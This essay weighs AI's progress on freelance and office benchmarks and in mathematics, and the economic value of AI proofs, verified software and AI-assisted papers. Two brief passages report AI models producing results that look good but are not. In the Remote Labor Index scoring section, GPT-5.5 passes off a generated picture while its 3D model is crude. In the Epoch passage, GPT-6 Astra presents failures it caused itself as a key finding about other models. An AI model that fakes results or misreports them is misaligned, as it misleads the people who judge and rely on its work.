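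The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

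OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same Astra model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Percentages from different tests can't be compared directly, and many of the freelance projects need a good eye or ear more than long reasoning. Still, the model failed about four out of five freelance jobs despite getting nearly everything right on one of the hardest mathematics tests.

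The time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. In the index's July results, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

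The scoring illustrates Hilton's point about feedback. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on earlier models. For GPT-5.5, the automated judge gave a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and supply a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude, which only someone who opened the design file would have seen. A developer who used such a judge for training would reward fakes of this kind.

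The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average professional fee of about $580. The true cost is lower because many attempts used less. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would come to at most about $360 per success. A client would still have to pay someone to check which results were good.

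Epoch AI ran a test closer to an ordinary office job. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that managers would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

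The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it set their limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No proof-checker would have caught this mistake in judging what a result means. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard.

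Epoch's results understate AI's usefulness in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed whenever AI masters them, AI will keep scoring poorly on the test even as it becomes able to do more of the job.

Scores on other tests of professional work range widely. On APEX-Agents, which covers multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the leading model scored 75.5%, according to *APEX Benchmarks* by Mercor, which built the test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12% on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They chose these fields because they expect AI to earn the most there, and they reject the approach of tests such as OpenAI's GDPval,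 which select fields by their share of GDP. The measured percentage of professional work that AI can do therefore depends heavily on who chooses the tasks.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but they would not take a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. The tasks start after somebody has talked to the client, found the files and written the brief. At the veterinary firm, that kind of work fills many of the 7,000 hours a year not spent coding.

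### Hilton's forecast and the events of 2026

Mathematics moved much faster than Hilton expected. He had forecast four to eight years, which meant 2029 to 2033, but the Riemann proof and its formal version came on the same day in November 2026 (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026). Hilton had named reliable translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code as one of two things still missing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

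AI may not yet meet Hilton's full standard. The Navier–Stokes proof took days, not hours, and OpenAI's October release covered only a small part of the problems its model had attempted. But many of those problems might take any human mathematician more than ten years to solve, so the model's failures don't show that AI falls short of the standard.

AI is further ahead in mathematics than in office work, and the gap is largest where work is hardest to check. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

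The length of the lag is still unknown. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects in about a year makes two years look more likely than five, at least for self-contained work with a brief. But that year does not properly test Hilton's forecast, which assumed that AI would not speed up AI research. That assumption is probably already false, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. Hilton also doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

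### Why rising scores do not show that mathematics was the cause

Models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at other things. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which would make little sense if scores on them were unrelated. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. The study found continuous improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few.

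The link is looser among models released at about the same time. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads the GDPx test but is also weak at software engineering. These reversals show that mathematics cannot be the only thing that matters, but it could still contribute, because a rival model's lead may come from more training on code.

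The broad correlation also cannot show that mathematics training caused the other gains. Newer AI models have more computing power and better data behind them, and their developers train them on code and office tasks as well as mathematics. All the scores would therefore rise together even if mathematics training improved only mathematics.

Several of these other causes, which have little to do with mathematics, could have raised the freelance scores. Many projects require an agent to operate design or video software, and agents have become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Center for AI Safety also gave its agents better tools in 2026, including a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

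### An experiment with mathematics-only training

Researchers have to control the training themselves to separate the effect of learning mathematics from everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by auditing more than 20 models that anyone can download. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gain over to other fields. The clearest difference between those that did and the rest was their training method.

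They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone, using about 47,000 problems. Two copies learned by imitating worked solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement, trying the problems itself and receiving a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores in percent. Of the two imitation copies, it includes the one that scored higher in mathematics.

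| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Code alone | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

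Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the coding score by 11 points, which is evidence that the skill carries over to commercially useful work. Imitation learning lowered the coding score by 8 points and more than halved the scores for conversation and following instructions. The model trained by imitation had apparently picked up habits that suit mathematics and little else. When the researchers asked it for a resignation email, its response was full of "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

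The average gains make the size of the carry-over look more certain than it is. Huan and colleagues measure it with a Transferability Index, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the index for other reasoning tests is about 80%. But most of that comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a gain of 511%. Without that test, the index falls to about 15%. Training by imitation raised the planning score just as much, so the original model may have had trouble answering in the required form, which almost any training would have fixed.

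The experiment also didn't include a copy of the model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something other than mathematics. Training on logic puzzles or programming might have helped equally. All the tests consist of short questions, which are very different from 11 hours of freelance work.

A better experiment would start with several copies of one capable model and give each the same amount of further training. Mathematics would make up 0%, 20% and 50% of the training for three of the copies, and ordinary material would make up the rest. A fourth copy would practise checkable puzzles that contain no mathematics. Each copy would then carry out real commissions, and judges would score the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If scores rose with the share of mathematics, and rose more than they did with puzzles, mathematics would be the cause. Researchers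 would have to repeat this with models of several sizes, because a 14-billion-parameter model like Huan's may learn differently from one many times larger.

They would also need many commissioned projects. With 240, two models that succeed about 20% of the time would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller effect from mathematics training could still be worth a great deal to the companies that sell AI.

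## What mathematical results have been worth outside mathematics

Even if skill in mathematics carries over poorly to other work, AI's theorems could themselves be valuable if people outside mathematics use them. The most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, matters enormously to number theorists, but hardly anyone else has had reason to do anything differently since 20 November.

### The Riemann proof

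Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the files contained comments, and a powerful rented computer took 21 hours to compile them all. "We don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, in *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which Grenada Chronicle reprinted from Al Jazeera.

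Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that he had exaggerated the length for fun, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages. On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau, working with others at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines. Checks described by Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* confirmed that it proves the same five theorems. Measured in lines, the output had shrunk by more than 99% in five days. The shorter version is more useful because a fairly ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two.

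People are still working out what the proof means. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have a small economic effect even if everyone understood it. A new fact has economic value when somebody acts differently because of it, and most people with a practical interest in the hypothesis already act as if it were true.

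Testing for prime numbers is the best example. RSA, an encryption method that protects many online payments, needs pairs of secret primes. A computer finds each prime by picking random numbers of about 300 digits and testing them until one is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln x is prime near a number x, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers of this size, that is about one in 710, or one in 355 if the computer skips even numbers. Sophie Schmieg explains in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that cryptographers rely on this rule to know how long it takes to make a key. Mathematicians proved the theorem in 1896 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

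In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for primes that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, by plusbeauxjours, notes that the ordinary hypothesis is not enough for this. Alpöge proved both, so Miller's test is now known to be always correct.

Few people need the guarantee. In 1980, Michael Rabin published a version of Miller's test that uses randomly chosen test numbers and assumes no hypothesis. A number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion trillion. To get the guarantee from Miller's version, a computer would try every test number up to 2(ln n)², where n is the candidate prime. For a 300-digit candidate, that is about a million test numbers, or 25,000 times the work of 40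 random rounds. Trying only the primes among them would still take about 2,000 times the work. For a bank, the extra work would protect against an error far less likely than a hardware fault.

Buzzard mentions other fast algorithms that are guaranteed to work only if the generalised hypothesis is true. Their users had already assumed it was because the evidence was strong, so their programs run exactly as they did before. A disproof would have been more disruptive, because programmers would have had to check which of these algorithms could fail.

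The proof doesn't break encryption either. Schmieg's short answer to what it means for cryptography is "nothing at all". Anyone can see the product of the two secret primes in an RSA key, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes. The Riemann hypothesis gives no method for factoring a particular product.

A fast method of factoring could break RSA, a form of public-key encryption. This general kind of encryption protects nearly every purchase, payment and health record sent online, as Bryan (2026) notes in *Is public-key encryption in danger of collapse?* Much of the immediate economic effect would be harm, as thieves read private data and companies rushed to replace their systems. Rumours spread in November that an AI company had found such a method, but as of 29 November nobody had published one or shown that they could break a full-sized RSA key, according to America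 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls the rumours irresponsible, though he also finds it puzzling that factoring is so hard.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute has not decided whether to pay it for the AI proof. Its president says the rules date from before AI. Paying the prize would only move money from the institute to the winner.

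### Algorithms with measurable savings

The clearest savings have come from less famous mathematics. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's first results, including a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. Mathematicians admired this result, but the paper reports no savings from it.

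Google saved money with a short new rule for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centres. A computer can run out of memory while its processor still has spare time, which is then wasted. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. If those resources cost $50 billion a year to own and run, the saving would be $350 million a year.

AlphaEvolve also made a heavily used routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken only about 5% of the original training time. Google keeps both savings unless competition forces it to lower its prices.

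Human mathematicians have produced larger gains in optimisation solvers, programs that search a vast number of possible plans for the best one. Airlines use them to assign crews, and factories use them to schedule production. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new solvers on the same problems. For plans that involve whole-number choices, such as whether to switch a power station on, better algorithms had made solvers about 50 times faster, and better computers had made them another 20 times faster. A plan that took a week to compute in 2001 therefore took about ten minutes in 2020.

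MISO, which runs the power grid across much of the American Midwest, uses such solvers to decide which power stations should run. *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings* (Carlson, Chen and colleagues, 2012) puts the savings from 2007 to 2010 at between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion. Part of that came from running many local systems as one, so the solvers account for only some of it. Most of the benefit went to power companies and their customers, while the makers of the solvers earned licence fees that were tiny in comparison.

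Google and MISO already ran operations so large that saving 1% was worth a great deal of money, and both could measure their costs before and after the change. The veterinary software firm could adopt the same scheduling rule for its rented servers, but it would save perhaps a few hundred dollars a year.

### Machine-checked software

The method that checks a theorem can also check a computer program, if someone first writes down exactly what the program must do. Checking programs this way used to cost far too much for ordinary software. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the code does everything its specification requires, and the proof took about 20 person-years. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost about $460 per line.

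In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are free collections of code that programmers build into their own products. Claude had to fix bugs in some of them first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this work with seL4, but the seL4 team proved that the whole kernel behaves as specified. The proofs for one of the 123 libraries, which is for RISC-V chips, establish only that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. So the cost of verification has fallen a lot, but comparing 123 libraries with seL4's 20 person-years can't tell us by how much.

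Proving even one narrow property of a program can be valuable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a memory error that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that analyses such risks for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion. A proof that the update could not read the wrong part of memory would have cost far less than that, even at several million dollars.

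The gains from verified libraries go mostly to the companies that build on them and to those companies' customers, who pay nothing for the proofs. Nobody has published an estimate of the savings, and it would be hard to make one because company accounts don't record crashes that were prevented.

AI has also made such proofs more necessary. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in the small program at the centre of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Breitner responded by building con-leche, a proof checker that has itself been proved unable to accept a false theorem. The Lean community was soon using it to check Alpöge's files. Some of the value of verified software therefore comes from protecting against dangers that AI has increased, and not all of that value should be counted as a net gain from AI.

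### Companies that sell proofs

Chip makers paid for proofs long before language models existed. In 1994 Intel had to replace Pentium processors that made division errors, at a cost of $475 million, and it later used formal proofs to check its arithmetic circuits. Start-ups that sell AI mathematics hope to find many more customers who want to avoid such expensive mistakes. Harmonic offers a theorem-proving system called Aristotle and sees software verification as a main use for it. Axiom Math raised $64 million in 2025, when press reports named quantitative trading firms as its likely first customers.

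Mathematicians themselves are unlikely to provide much revenue. David Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, later advised a friend who wanted to start a business in AI for pure mathematics. He calls this "a tiny market" (Bessis, *The fall of the theorem economy*). The only useful products he could think of were literature search tools and proof-writing assistants, both difficult to price and sell. He would have preferred to copy Wolfram Research, which sells mathematical software to a much larger market of scientists and engineers.

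Bessis also describes a more cynical plan: a start-up builds something striking but useless, appears to have solved a major scientific problem, and waits for a technology giant to buy it. If some start-ups work this way, their famous theorems are advertising, and the money start-ups raise is poor evidence that anyone is buying proofs now.

### National studies of mathematics

Advocates of mathematics often quote a much larger number. Deloitte's *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2012) credited mathematics with £208 billion of British output in 2010, or 16% of the total. Deloitte added up the value produced by jobs that involve mathematical research or require tools derived from it, such as many in banking and computer services. It counted 2.8 million of these jobs, about a tenth of all jobs in Britain. The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences later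 estimated £495 billion, or 20% of output, for 2023. Similar studies put the share at about 15% in France and 10% in Spain.

These figures are reasonable estimates of how much work depends on mathematics, but they don't measure the value of a new theorem. Nearly all office work also depends on the alphabet, so the same method would attribute most of the economy to it. Adding a 27th letter would still not make anyone richer. Similarly, a bank's risk analyst uses probability theory that is decades or centuries old. If all new research in mathematics had stopped in 2009, nearly all of Deloitte's £208 billion would still have been produced in 2010.

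The increase from 16% to 20% doesn't show that newer results were valuable either. The share rises whenever employers hire more data analysts or pay programmers better than other staff, even if they all use old mathematics.

Another tempting method starts from mathematicians' pay. Suppose a country employs 5,000 research mathematicians at $100,000 each, or $500 million a year, and AI makes them ten times as productive. Their work would then seem to be worth $5 billion a year, a gain of $4.5 billion. Hulten's theorem also starts from costs, and it gives a very small effect on the economy because mathematicians' pay is such a small part of it.

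Estimating the value of theorems from mathematicians' pay can give a figure that is far too high. Universities pay mathematicians partly to teach, which AI that proves theorems doesn't do. When theorems become ten times as plentiful, people are also likely to start with the most useful ones, so the rest add less.

It can also be far too low, because everyone can use the same idea at once. An hour a programmer spends fixing one clinic's booking system helps only that clinic, but if a mathematician finds a faster way to plan a power grid, every grid operator in the world can use it without hiring the mathematician again. Even the low estimate of MISO's savings is about $525 million a year, more than the whole payroll in this example. A single reusable idea can therefore be worth more than a country's total spending on mathematicians, while thousands of others can be worth nothing outside mathematics.

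A better estimate would compare users' costs before and after they adopted a particular result. This is feasible for a scheduling rule but nearly impossible for a theorem whose uses may be 50 years away. Such distant uses also count for little in an economic calculation made today. At an interest rate of 5%, a benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $87 million now.

### Understanding as the product

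Many mathematicians think all such calculations value the wrong thing. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They wrote that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop (quoted in Gans, 2026, *The Mathematicians are struggling*). Bessis takes the same position and quotes William Thurston, an earlier medallist: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

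Bessis explains that people rarely had to choose between the two because, until recently, a mathematician could usually solve a famous problem only by inventing new concepts. A proof was therefore good evidence of new understanding. AI can now supply the proof without the concepts. In his example, the start-up Math Inc used AI to produce a correct 200,000-line formal proof about packing spheres, but Lean's volunteers did not want it in their shared library because its parts were hard to reuse. He also imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. The real proof was more than eight times as long.

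The medallists say in their statement that mathematicians discuss and simplify a proof until it fits into a textbook, and that some of the ideas become tools for the whole population decades or centuries later. If they are right, understanding is the bottleneck between a proof and its economic uses.

The experience of 2026 partly supports them. OpenAI's hundreds of papers were so hard to follow that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues asked volunteers to help rewrite them (*oai-math-revised*, 2026). On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Readability also has commercial value. Google's engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule to a less transparent kind of AI partly because they could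 read and debug it.

But AI may also help people understand proofs faster. Jay reports that only about 6.6% of Alpöge's original code was the final argument. The rest, which other people might reuse, built up the mathematics that the argument needs, much of it new to Lean. Claude helped to write the second edition, which included the rewrite of 25 November. That edition has about 300,000 lines, with notes to guide human readers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that human experts have already unpacked. One of them called its implications "staggering".

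Economists were less worried than the medallists. Gans argues that people had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem long enough that they should already have gained most of the benefit of trying to solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem may be a counterexample, because mathematicians had worked on it for over 300 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and his proof still introduced methods that number theorists use today. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects large benefits that nobody can foresee yet, and suggests that universities could give pay and promotions to people who explain AI's proofs. Bloomberg Economics, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI抢走了数学家的快乐，经济学家却松了口气* (2026), thinks that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, mathematicians may also move towards applied problems, where a person still has to decide what to ask.

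### New uses for cheap proofs

Verified software is the best counterexample to the view that only understanding matters. A company that uses one of the 123 libraries benefits if the code can't crash, even if no human reads the proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a text that gives people no insight should not count as a proof, but the company benefits whether or not the text counts as one. Bessis himself accepts that unreadable formal proofs may keep significant value.

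Cheaper proofs about software could also create new demand. When a proof took years of expert work, only the makers of chips, aircraft and a few other critical products could justify one. Suppose the veterinary software firm would pay $2,000 for a proof that two receptionists can never book the same appointment. It would buy nothing if the price were $200,000, but at $50 per proof it might also order proofs for ten other features. Past spending on proofs would therefore be a poor guide to the size of this market.

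The new market would cover only expensive failures that people can describe precisely in advance. Researchers could begin to measure its size by comparing crashes and security breaches in products that use verified libraries with those in similar products that don't.

AI's mathematical skill could also make old theorems more useful. Bessis thinks the existing literature contains a huge number of unused connections, because a mathematician reads only a few hundred papers in a career, while AI models can train on nearly the whole literature. For example, in the 1950s the physicist Allan Cormack began working out the mathematics needed for the CT scanner, which builds a picture of the inside of the body from X-rays. He learned only about 14 years later that Johann Radon had solved the problem in 1917, in a paper that an AI model could have pointed him to in a minute.

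Even if Cormack had known of Radon's formula, the CT scanner might not have reached hospitals any sooner. Cormack published his own formula in 1963 and 1964, and almost nobody responded. Hospitals got the scanner only after Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built a working machine. He had developed his method without using either formula.

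## Whether more research papers mean more discoveries

Cormack's two neglected papers added as much to the publication totals of their day as any other two. Economists therefore prefer to judge research by its results, such as denser computer chips or larger harvests. By that standard, each researcher had been achieving less and less for decades before AI began to write papers.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

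Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a piece of accounting:

growth = number of researchers × research productivity

Growth here means growth in something useful, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Research productivity is that growth per researcher, so the number of papers isn't part of the calculation.

For about half a century, chip density doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than one-eighteenth as much to it. Over about four decades, research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep progress steady.

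Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of a highly skilled worker, so spending on a new laboratory or a rented supercomputer also counts as extra researchers. They found the same pattern in crop yields, in medicine and in the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth. According to Nintil, a blog on science and technology, a follow-up study found this pattern outside the United States too.

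For questions about economic growth, doublings are a better unit of chip progress than transistors added, because economic growth is also a percentage and a fixed number of extra transistors matters less as chips get bigger. Measured in transistors added per researcher, chip research has become vastly more productive, since going from a billion transistors to two billion adds a million times as many as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

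### Papers written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI use in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, noted which words it used more often, and searched newer abstracts for the same pattern. They then compared how each author's output changed after the first sign of AI use with how output changed for similar authors who showed no sign of it.

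Authors who started using AI posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gain was largest among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the site, compared with 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from writing English faster. This leaves researchers more time for research, but their experiments still take as long as before.

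These percentages may be too high, because the method can only detect AI use in a month when the author posts a paper. The recorded date of adoption will therefore tend to fall in a period when the author is posting many papers. Scientists who are about to publish a lot may also be the first to try a chatbot. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the increase.

To judge quality, the researchers scored the complexity of each paper's writing by the length of its words and sentences, and checked whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. This doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average,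 but it does mean that editors can no longer take complex writing as a sign of careful work.

Experts have to read the papers instead, and they are scarce. The conference needed about 28,000 referee reports, nearly four per submission. If submissions rose by 36%, it would need another 10,000. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could check papers for errors as well as write them, but they are unsure whether this would help referees or create new problems.

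If all the extra papers were as useful as the old ones, a one-off gain of 36% in each researcher's discoveries would make up for less than five years of decline at the rate seen in chip research. The study ended before any reasoning model came out, and today's models are far better than the ones it covered. In mathematics, a company can now post hundreds of AI-written papers in a day. The increase in papers is probably larger now, and checking them has become a bigger problem too.

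### AI as a research method

Many scientists use AI to analyse data, and did so long before chatbots existed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI. Its definition of AI includes statistical methods that are decades old. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

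Giving a scientist AI would not necessarily triple her output, because laboratories with money, data and good programmers are more likely to use AI and would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still published more than non-users with similar early careers, but this comparison only partly accounts for the differences between laboratories.

The same study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place every paper in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers, and scientists engaged 22% less with one another's work. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with the rest, though the paper's summary describes it as a shrinking of the topics that science studies. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they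 cannot have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much.

The availability of data seems to explain the clustering. Topics with plenty of data attracted AI research, whereas funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference. For example, a biologist with a new AI method will naturally try it on a protein with 10,000 measurements before one with twelve.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI seems instead to broaden what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to those who came through Google. Authors who took up language models also cited newer and slightly less famous work. AI could broaden scientists' reading and still narrow their choice of topics, since a chatbot may lead a scientist to an obscure book while the need for data draws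 her to a crowded topic.

### What followed AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and most drugs work by fitting into part of that shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had solved about 150,000 structures this way between the 1970s and the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. By a simple count of structures, the field's output had grown more than a thousandfold.

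*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) follows AlphaFold's effects through several stages of research. Laboratories kept doing slow experiments to determine protein structures at the same rate as before, and by early 2024 most of the new structures rested on data that scientists had collected after AlphaFold's release. This may be partly habit, since people like to do what they are good at, but the predictions also have real limits. In one careful comparison, about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also usually shows a protein in its default state, while a drug designer may want to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached.

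Experimenters did use AlphaFold's predictions to work faster. Scientists can work out a protein's structure from X-ray data more easily if they start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins with no close relative whose structure has been solved, more than half of the structures made this way now start from an AlphaFold prediction, counting only those where the scientists named their starting point.

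Hill and Stein then looked at other research on about 570,000 well-documented proteins. Fewer than 7% of these already had an experimental structure, so scientists learned much more from AlphaFold about the rest. Papers on the rest rose by about 23% relative to papers on proteins with known structures, and the rise remained after Hill and Stein adjusted for a slight earlier trend in the same direction. One protein without an experimental structure, Tmem81, had no known role in reproduction until the biochemist Andrea Pauli's team used AlphaFold's prediction to propose that it helps sperm recognise eggs. The team confirmed this with experiments on zebrafish.

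However, the 23% is a relative figure, so it does not show that biologists discovered more in total. If papers on solved proteins fell from 100 to 90 and papers on unsolved ones rose from 100 to 111, the relative rise would be 23%, but biologists would have published only one more paper overall. Some of the effect may therefore come from scientists changing subject, which could still be worthwhile if they had been neglecting the unsolved proteins.

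The effect seems to disappear at the next stage. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to the chosen protein. Hill and Stein found no increase through 2024 in published tests of this kind on the newly predicted proteins. They could have missed a modest increase, because their estimate is imprecise and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished.

The headline results are more positive in a study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which covers 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. Google DeepMind (2025) cites its finding that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Research linked to AlphaFold was also twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles. But typical work is an easy comparison, and AlphaFold often did about as well as other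 leading methods in the field. The Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods.

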